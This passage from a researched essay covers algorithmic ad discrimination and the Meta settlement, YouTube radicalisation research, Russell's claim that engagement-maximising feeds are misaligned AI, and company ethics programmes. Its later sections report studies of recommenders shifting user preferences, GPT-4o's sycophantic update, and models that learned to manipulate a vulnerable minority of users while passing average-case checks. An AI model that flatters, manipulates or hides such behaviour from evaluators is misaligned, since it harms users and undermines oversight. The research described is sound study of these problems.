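*women: (2.0 − 1.9) ÷ (2.3 − 1.9) = 25%*

If 1,000 men and 1,000 women each have one advertising space to fill, 750 men and 250 women see the job advertisement, producing an average of 21.5 clicks. Showing it to 500 of each would have produced 21, so the system gains only half a click by making the audience three-quarters male. If cosmetics companies bid up the price of reaching women by a tenth of a cent, no women see the job advertisement.

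A recent study of Google gives a real but milder case. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examines a US state agency's advertisements for a website that helps people start businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. For 31 weeks it ran two campaigns whose settings differed only in what Google was to maximise, which was clicks on the advertisement in the first and further clicks on useful links within the site in the second. Among users whom Google had labelled male or female, men received 55.0% of the showings in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men clicked on the advertisement more often, but women were slightly more likely to go on and use the site. Google's auctions are closed to outsiders, so the researchers could not prove that this difference in behaviour caused the difference in showings.

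The agency could partly correct the skew by setting separate budgets for showing the advertisement to men and women. This cut men's share of showings in the click campaign to 52.2%, but made the showings more expensive. US landlords and employers cannot do the same, because the platforms do not allow demographic targeting for housing, jobs or credit. This rule prevents landlords from excluding Black users, but it also prevents landlords who want to reach Black users from making sure that they see the advertisement.

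### What the 2022 settlement changed

Facebook chose to have HUD's charge heard in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta, and announced a settlement the same day. The case was the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged both disparate treatment, meaning that Meta deliberately classified users by protected characteristics, and disparate impact, meaning that its algorithms affected protected groups differently, regardless of intent. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed but a trivial sum for the company. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users who resembled their existing customers, and agreed to change its ad delivery system.

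The result was the Variance Reduction System. For each housing advertisement, it compares two audiences: the users eligible under the advertiser's targeting, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind they see, and the users who see this one. If women make up 50% of the first audience and 40% of the second, the variance is 10%. When the audiences differ, the software raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. In the earlier job example, a 10% higher bid for women would make the job worth 2.2 cents for everyone and close the gap.

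In January 2023, the Justice Department announced targets for Meta to meet by the end of that year. Variance was to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer would check Meta's compliance, under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran the same advertisements with and without the housing label that switches the system on. Meta may reject a real housing advertisement that lacks the label, so the researchers advertised things like hair products, golf and university courses. In all 18 tests by race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate Meta's baseline from the corrected advertisements,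 which makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Even so, the system clearly had an effect, because products with very different customers ended up with similar audiences. There was much less variance by sex to correct.

On average, the system reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.82% and raised the advertiser's cost per person by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups, so the audience became more equal but neither group gained. Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it seemed to have little effect. The audience for the hair advertisement was 60–65% Black with no label, 55–60% when the researchers labelled the advertisement as a job or credit offer, and about 43–44% when they labelled it as housing.

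Imana and colleagues also found loopholes in the settlement. Its targets are based on showings instead of people, so a platform could show a job advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman and score perfectly. All but the smallest advertisements also count equally toward the targets, however often each is shown. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings, so a platform could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this. But the official reviewer, which Meta pays, could not easily have found out, because it works from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test advertisements.

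### Other origins of the fairness agenda

Facebook's advertisements became a standard example of algorithmic bias, but Sweeney had already studied Google's in 2013. MediaPost's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Prevent Minorities From Seeing Ads* pointed out that a White House report on big data had warned about discriminatory personalised advertising two years before ProPublica's test of Facebook. The test was part of ProPublica's "Machine Bias" series, which had begun in May of the same year with a report on COMPAS, the court software for predicting reoffending.

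The COMPAS risk-scoring software probably did more than Facebook to make fairness a technical subject. ProPublica studied the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both claims were correct, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect risk score cannot in general meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. A large literature on the definition of fairness grew out of that dispute, independently of social media.

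*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, similarly tested face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Much of the discussion that followed was about datasets with too few dark-skinned faces, which developers can at least begin to fix by collecting better data.

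Better data would not help in the job example above, because the predictions are already correct. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that if one group really does engage more with an advertisement, delivering it equally across groups makes the system perform worse by its own measure, however accurate its predictions. The harm comes from the objective of maximising clicks, so reducing the harm means accepting fewer clicks. This is the most distinctive lesson AI ethics could take from the Facebook case, and it is close to what AI safety researchers were already writing about badly specified goals.

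### Outside audits and the law

The Facebook case also improved the methods for auditing platforms from outside. Ali and colleagues needed only an advertiser's account, and later teams copied their use of paired advertisements. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising to minors, treats outside tests as a way to check the audit reports that European law requires of the largest platforms.

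European equality bodies have accepted such tests as evidence. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran job advertisements on Facebook and reported in 2023 that the audiences split along gender lines. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights agreed that this research raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. The institute said in its decision of February 18, 2025, that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October and gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the French ruling, Reuters reported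 in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

The link to American audit laws is weaker. Members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act within two weeks of HUD's charge, but the timing alone does not show that the charge prompted the bill. New York City's 2021 law requires yearly bias audits of automated tools that screen job candidates, so an employer could pass the audit even if a platform had shown the vacancy almost entirely to men.

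HUD drew the connection to AI more directly in 2024, when it issued guidance warning that targeted advertisements, especially those using AI, could unlawfully exclude protected groups even without intent, according to NAHRO's *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices*. In April 2026, HUD announced that it had withdrawn the guidance, effective September 2025, Orrick (2026) reported. In January 2026, it had also proposed rescinding its disparate impact rules, which would leave courts to decide without them when unintended discrimination violates the Fair Housing Act, according to Lehman (2026) in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

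The housing groups have remained interested in AI. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) has a section on AI in 2025, which NFHA calls "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation". In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment. NFHA (2026) welcomed the guidance.

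## YouTube's recommendations and the claim that social media was misaligned AI

Software that maximises clicks can skew the audience for a job advertisement without anyone intending it. In 2018 critics made the much bigger claim that YouTube's recommendations, which were designed to keep people watching, were leading them to political extremism. The following year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that social media feeds were already a case of misalignment, meaning a gap between what an AI system in effect pursues and what people want from it. This argument is the most direct link between the techlash and AI safety. Russell's reasoning holds under certain conditions, but most researchers who looked for the effect critics had described found far less of it than they had claimed.

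### The charge against YouTube

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, wrote software that searched the site and then followed whatever YouTube recommended next. In February 2018 the Guardian reported on the videos he had collected this way before the 2016 US election. Of the 643 that clearly took a side, 551 favoured Donald Trump.

A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described in the New York Times what YouTube had recommended to her. After she watched Trump's rallies, it suggested videos of white supremacists and Holocaust deniers. Videos of Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts that these included the claim that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. She noticed the same pattern outside politics, where videos about vegetarianism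 led to videos about veganism. YouTube, she wrote, "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". When Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) set out to test the claim in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, they quoted that sentence and YouTube's own statement that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time.

Tufekci reported what one person saw. Chaslot's software had no viewing history, so it could not show what YouTube recommended to real users. Neither Tufekci nor Chaslot could say whether anyone's opinions had changed. In 2019 YouTube announced it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later said this had halved the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations. Most researchers collected their data after that change, so their studies cannot settle what YouTube was recommending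 when Tufekci wrote.

### Russell's argument

Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers about the danger of giving machines the wrong objective. One of his examples was a feed designed only to get people to click. He argued that changing users so that their clicks became easier to predict would serve this goal better than showing them what they already liked. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he wrote, so the algorithm would learn to push users toward such views, even though it has no understanding of politics. He blamed this for a revival of fascism and thought it might yet break up NATO and the European Union. "Not bad for a few lines of code," he added, and invited readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

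Bostrom's paperclip machine was a thought experiment about the future. Russell's example had the same structure, a badly chosen goal and a system good at pursuing it, but his readers used the system on their phones. His underlying theory predated the techlash. The research agenda he co-wrote to accompany the open letter of January 2015 already discussed machines that do what their makers specify instead of what they want. The techlash gave him an illustration that his readers were already angry about.

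### When it pays to change the user

A small example shows what the argument needs. Suppose a viewer clicks on a balanced video with probability 0.5 and on an extreme one with probability 0.4. Seeing one extreme video, however, raises the probability of a click on the next extreme video to 0.8. Over two rounds, the expected numbers of clicks are:

*balanced, then balanced: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0*

*extreme, then extreme: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2*

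A one-step learner, which picks whatever is most likely to get a click now, shows the balanced video. The viewer has not changed, so it shows another balanced video in the second round, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks. A learner that plans over both rounds gets 0.1 fewer expected clicks in the first round but 0.3 more in the second, for a total of 1.2.

Over two rounds, changing the viewer is worthwhile only if the probability for the second extreme video rises above 0.6. Over ten rounds, a probability above about 0.51 is enough if the change lasts. A system that plans further ahead can therefore benefit from smaller changes in people.

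Even a system that plans ahead will learn to change users' tastes only if what it shows them alters what they click on later and it can detect this effect in its data. The effect is hard to detect because users ignore nearly everything a feed recommends, and one video's influence on someone's tastes a month later is probably tiny compared with that of everything else that happens to them in that month. An algorithm may gain far more by getting better at predicting what people already like.

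A one-step learner can also do damage by exploiting a change in the viewer that it wasn't optimizing to cause. Most such systems occasionally try something unusual to see how it performs. If the learner in the example shows one extreme video as a trial, the viewer's probability of clicking on the next one is 0.8, so the learner shows only extreme videos from then on.

The example also doesn't show whether the rise from 0.4 to 0.8 means that the viewer became more extreme or that they discovered a channel that had suited them all along. The clicks would look the same in both cases, but only the first is the manipulation that worried Russell.

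### Measuring and penalising preference shifts

Russell and three colleagues, including Carroll and Dragan, turned the argument into a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each user's tastes and each item as directions on a circle, with users engaging more with items closer to their tastes. At every step the recommender offers a selection, the user picks something, and the user's tastes drift towards whatever seems likely to be on offer in future. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes lay in certain parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. Because this builds in Russell's premise, the simulation can show what follows from the premise but cannot show that real people behave this way.

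Researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise the total reward over a sequence of actions. The second recommender moved nearly everyone's tastes to the same point on the circle. The first moved them in the same direction, but much less.

Engagement alone cannot reveal that anything is wrong, because the users with altered tastes are happily clicking. Carroll and colleagues therefore also asked how well the chosen items would have suited two other versions of the same person: the user as they were at the start, and the user as they would have become if the recommendations had been random. They called the second kind of change "natural". Adding both measures to the training objective penalises a recommender for moving people elsewhere:

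*objective = engagement with current tastes + a × match with starting tastes + b × match with natural tastes*

Here a and b are weights that the designer chooses, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. The results, as totals over a sequence of recommendations, were:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
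| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but it showed people things they would have found worthless at the start. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also cut the planner's engagement by 30%, to below that of the one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably consider it significant.

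A real company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tried training the recommender on a model of users learned from 7,500 simulated histories of choices. The penalty still worked. However, the method requires an assumption about how people choose given their tastes, and a random feed is an odd standard for how tastes naturally develop. The penalty would also count against a service whose repeated recommendations led someone to love opera. The researchers accept that their method will flag some harmless changes.

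*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result from a simpler simulation, in which a standard learning algorithm learned to increase its reward by shifting simulated users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

### Which feeds plan ahead

Facebook's 2018 formula was a one-step score, so Russell's argument in its pure form does not apply to it. But by 2022, reinforcement learning was spreading in the industry. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube, Meta and others that had improved the performance of live systems, and Facebook had used the technique to decide which notifications to send.

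The New York Times reported in June 2019 that a Google researcher had described a recommendation system that planned ahead as YouTube's most successful launch in two years. It had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. Planning ahead was therefore profitable, but it only modestly improved a system that worked without it. YouTube's researchers published their account of it only at the end of 2018, so it is a poor explanation for anything that happened in the 2016 election.

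Engineers can also do the planning that a feed's software does not. They compare versions of the feed over weeks and keep the one that brings users back, so after enough rounds the feed might change its users in profitable ways even though none of its code plans ahead. This worry about how companies develop feeds is reasonable, but much harder to test than a claim about an algorithm.

### What viewing records show

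*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) gave the critics their best early support. The study covered mainstream media channels and three other groups. The alt-right promoted white supremacist ideas. Members of the "alt-lite" flirted with those ideas but denied being white supremacists. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a group of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects like race and IQ. YouTube does not publish who watches what, so the researchers tracked the people who had written 72 million comments on 330,925 videos.

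The researchers followed people who in 2017 had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels. Among those they could still follow a year later, about 12% had commented on alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of people who began with mainstream media. Working backwards from 2018, the researchers traced roughly 40% of alt-right commenters to alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels.

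So people did move, but the study provides much less evidence about why. The researchers collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated someone clicking on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five recommended channels, the simulated visitor came across the alt-right about once in 25 attempts. When the visitor followed recommended videos instead, which is closer to how people use the site, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. The recommendations were not personalised, and Ribeiro and colleagues say they could not determine what part the software had played. Podcasters in these groups often appeared on one another's shows, and Trump's campaign brought all of them attention, so viewers had other ways to find the alt-right.

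*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, which includes the months Tufekci was writing about. Far-right videos made up 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019. In sessions of 20 videos or more, they were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. If recommendations were drawing people in, they should have become more common as a session went on. Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right websites.

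People reached 36% of the far-right videos they watched from another YouTube video and 8% from YouTube's personalised homepage. Recommendations could therefore have played a part in about 44% of these views, compared with 51% for mainstream left-wing videos, so there is no sign that the software favoured the far right. The records covered only desktop computers and did not include recommendations that people ignored.

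Chen and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the videos they watched, and the recommendations beside them, from July to December 2020. They also defined the "rabbit hole", which earlier critics had not done. In their definition, a viewer follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel than the one they are watching, while subscribed to no channel of that more extreme type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants, or 1% of participants if only moves to openly extremist channels count.

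Most of the audience had chosen to watch extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85% of views, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching. Many viewers had expressed strong resentment of women or Black people in a survey two years earlier. But 41% of the recommendations beside extremist videos pointed to other extremist videos. Three per cent of American adults is also several million people, and the researchers call their figures a lower bound.

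### Whose taste is it?

Even these records don't separate what people want from what the software offers them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two with automated accounts. They took 125 real viewing histories from 2021 and 2022, most of them from far-right viewers. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations instead. One clicked on the top recommendation, one on a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one on a random recommendation from the homepage.

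On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied a human user's viewing. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When a bot switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube served people more extreme videos than they would have picked for themselves, but weaker evidence against Russell's claim, which was about where people's tastes come from. If YouTube had turned someone into an extremist in 2017, a bot that copied that person's viewing in 2021 would still have watched more extreme videos than the software recommended. Chen and colleagues raise the similar possibility that the people most at risk had changed before YouTube altered its system.

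The literature looks more divided than it is because researchers have asked different questions. *Systematic review*, a survey of earlier work, found that six of seven studies implicated recommendations in routes to extremist videos. One of the six had found that a viewer could get from an anti-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks, which shows that a route exists but doesn't show that many people take it. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* used bots that followed long trails of suggestions, and found drift in the direction Tufekci described. On a scale from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right, the average video shown moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing bots.

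### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can test directly whether a feed changes its users' opinions. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. In another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. According to the Science Media Centre's *The impact of Meta's algorithms during the 2020 US election*, the four papers published in July 2023 found that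 algorithms strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing them had little effect on political attitudes over three months.

Critics later found that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed after election day, and that users' exposure to trustworthy news rose until the following March. For part of the experiment, then, the researchers were comparing the time-ordered feed with a version of the algorithm that showed more trustworthy news than usual. This mainly affects the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content. It also makes the experiment a less fair test of the feed that people had been complaining about since 2016.

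*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people, using an imitation of YouTube that the researchers built. In the first three, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations. Some were shown two videos on each side of the issue, while others were shown three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that did not. In the fourth, participants could not choose what to watch, and some saw a sequence that the researchers had arranged to become steadily more extreme.

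The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones. The largest effect of slanted recommendations on opinion that the researchers report was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. In most groups they detected no effect, although the experiments were large enough to pick up effects of 0.02 to 0.04. However, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, and Tufekci's claim was about months or years. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out slow effects, or effects on a small and vulnerable group.

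The best evidence so far that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X, which Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and her colleagues ran without the company's involvement. PsyPost reported that X's algorithm had shifted users' political opinions to the right. The shift appeared among people who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithm for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched the other way did not move back. While the algorithm was on, people had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts after it was turned off. That may also explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since they took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years.

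This result supports part of Russell's argument, because the software had a lasting effect on people. But the shift was to the right, not to both extremes, and nothing suggests that the algorithm was making people easier to predict. X's feed may simply have promoted conservative posts because they got more engagement.

Researchers are still trying to identify the small group of people whom YouTube may make more extreme. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) compares a year of viewing by 52 people whose attitudes became more extreme between two surveys with that of 286 people whose attitudes did not change. The first group watched more videos about gaming, science and vehicles, and the second watched more comedy, music and films. Because the sample is small and the study was not an experiment, these differences may reflect the kind of people who become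 more extreme more than any effect of YouTube.

### A cause for effective altruists

The idea that feeds were misaligned AI had practical consequences among effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good and have funded much of the research on AI safety. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon, proposed that some of them should work on recommender systems. It opens with quotations from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that later called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, and from a former Facebook vice-president who said the company had helped to destroy how society works. These quotations are among the clearest documentary evidence that the techlash reached people who worried about advanced AI.

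Most of the essay was about AI safety, though. Vendrov and Nixon argued that building a feed that serves people's considered wishes would require solving many of the same problems as building a much more capable AI that does so, such as learning what people value from limited feedback and resisting manipulation by outsiders. Billions of people already used feeds, so researchers could find out quickly which ideas worked. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommendations would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem for advanced AI.

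They also estimated the direct benefit of better recommendations. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov admitted to very low confidence in the essay's numbers. The essay also listed dangers, including that well-behaved feeds might give people false confidence in AI generally.

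Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter on the field, was unconvinced that there was a problem to solve. He found that the essay's evidence of harm consisted of four links: two to news articles, one to a paper on what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one about phones reducing people's mental capacity, which could as easily be the fault of email. He argued that without a specific, demonstrated fault, nobody could tell whether a change would make things better or worse, though he did not claim that feeds were harmless. For example, a system trained on people's considered judgements might take away the mindless fun they had come for, or behave terribly in situations that the training examples did not cover.

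Shah also doubted the analogy. He worried that advanced AI might deliberately make plans in new situations, whereas he thought most recommenders just repeated what had worked. He thought people who cared about advanced AI should work on it directly.

In a note dated October 18, 2021 at the top of his essay with Nixon, Vendrov conceded that the evidence of concrete harm from recommender systems is "quite weak and speculative", but added that the main argument does not depend on it. That is fair, since feeds could be a good place to practise alignment even if they had never hurt anyone, but the essay had drawn much of its urgency from the harm. The exchange also shows that at least some AI safety researchers checked the techlash's claims rather than simply absorbing them, and that one publicly changed his mind.

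### What "misaligned" came to mean

People kept calling feeds misaligned despite doubts about radicalisation, partly because the word has more than one meaning. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers first used "AI alignment" to mean keeping very capable future systems from pursuing goals of their own. Others later applied it to systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and to systems that do not worsen social problems. A feed that maximises clicks exactly as its designers asked is aligned in the developers' sense but may be badly misaligned in the social one. It has no plan to take control of anything, so we can learn little from it about the danger the term originally described. People who hear only that social media was misaligned AI may not be able to tell which of these problems the speaker means.

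In the version of Russell's argument now in circulation, the software no longer has to plan ahead or try to change anyone. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that people's quick reactions, such as anger and envy, are frequent and easy to predict, while their considered judgements are rare and leave few traces in the data. A system trained on clicks therefore learns mainly about the quick reactions, shows people more of what provokes them, and then trains on the results. Lerman uses this to explain political hostility, eating disorders and several other problems. The claim about what the system learns is well supported, since engagement is plainly an imperfect measure of what people value. The claim that this explains so many problems goes well beyond the experiments on attitudes, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute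 whether social media causes the decline in young people's mental health.

### Chatbots trained to please

The same problem recurred in language models, where it is much easier to observe. After a chatbot's initial training on text, people usually compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This training uses approval as a proxy for helpfulness, as a feed uses clicks as a proxy for satisfaction. People who like being told that they are right can approve of replies that don't help them.

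In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that five leading chatbots tended to agree with users even when the users were wrong. In the data used for training, people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched their own views, and they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating people for giving up their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and that this had weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers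 had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a limited release seemed to like it, and the tests OpenAI used to approve launches did not include one for sycophancy.

The case for calling this misalignment is stronger than it was for YouTube, because anyone could read the replies, the company identified a likely cause, and the behaviour receded when the company restored the older version. The behaviour is also simpler than what Russell described, since the update exploited a liking for praise that people already had and did not need to change them first. His argument would apply more fully to a chatbot whose developers rewarded it for bringing users back next week or next month, because making people dependent on it could then increase its reward. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over harm to minors have since made similar accusations.

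Micah Carroll, who had led the work on preference shifts in feeds, later worked with Marcus Williams and others to study manipulation by language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on approval from simulated users, only some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when these were just 2% of users, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company checking average behaviour could easily miss that, just as an experiment on the average YouTube viewer could miss harm to a few. Adding safety training and using another model to filter out the worst replies both helped in some of their tests, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

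## Company ethics programmes and the charge of ethics washing

Between 2016 and 2020, the companies that ran social media feeds and online advertisements hired AI ethics staff, published principles and paid for university research. Critics called much of this ethics washing, meaning that companies used ethics programmes to look responsible and forestall binding rules. The programmes created many of the jobs in AI ethics, so it matters whether the social media scandals prompted them. In most cases, the programmes' founders gave other reasons for starting them.

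### What the founders said

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that would recommend good practice, on September 28, 2016. Writing for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Suleyman (2016) discussed public understanding and open discussion in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, and mentioned no scandal. Reporters assumed the companies wanted to calm public fears about robots. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) classed job losses as a rational public fear and machines ruling the earth as an irrational or premature one. The launch came six weeks before Trump's election, so the techlash that followed the election cannot have caused it.

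DeepMind opened its own ethics unit in October 2017, when Facebook was already in trouble over Russian interference. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, the unit's heads, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote about keeping AI under human control and cited research on racism in criminal justice algorithms. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* reported that DeepMind had been preparing the unit for 18 months, which would put its start at about April 2016. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) pointed to DeepMind's own scandal over its improper use of health data.

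Google published its AI principles on June 7, 2018, less than three months after the Cambridge Analytica story, but because of a dispute over the Pentagon's Project Maven. Under a September 2017 contract, Google was supplying the project with AI to identify objects in drone video. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract. It announced seven principles and four kinds of AI that it would not build, including weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Kelleher noted that Google had not said which weapons or which norms it meant. Greene (2018), the head of Google's cloud business, also discussed the principles alongside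 Maven in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, though she said the company had seen the need for them when it first considered the contract, before anyone protested.

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to advise it on hard cases under the principles. Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* described the council as an attempt to avoid another Maven. Fortune (2019) reported that Google employees demanded the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants. According to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019), another member resigned,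 and the choice of a drone company executive revived worries about military work. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it.

In January 2019, Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to start an institute for AI ethics. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran applied machine learning at Facebook, announced the gift in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019), which mentioned fairness, safety and privacy but no controversy. Kahn (2019), in *Facebook endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM*, described the two years of criticism that the announcement omitted, from German lawmakers among others, over fake news, terrorist propaganda, hate speech and privacy.

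Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability has the clearest link to social media. Its co-founder Luca Belli writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that in 2017 social media companies in particular were realising that their products might have serious effects on society.

Companies have good reason not to mention a scandal when announcing something they are proud of, so these statements are weak evidence about motives. People who did the work were more candid. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of them responsible for ethics. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Metcalf and colleagues trace that pressure to Cambridge Analytica, but also to racial bias in risk scores and face recognition, and to tools for the battlefield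 and immigration enforcement.

### Principles by the dozen

The number of written AI ethics principles grew faster than the number of ethics teams. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* counted 117 documents published between 2015 and 2020, and private companies published more of them than any other group. The yearly count peaked at 45 in 2018.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich compared 84 AI ethics documents in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency came up in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

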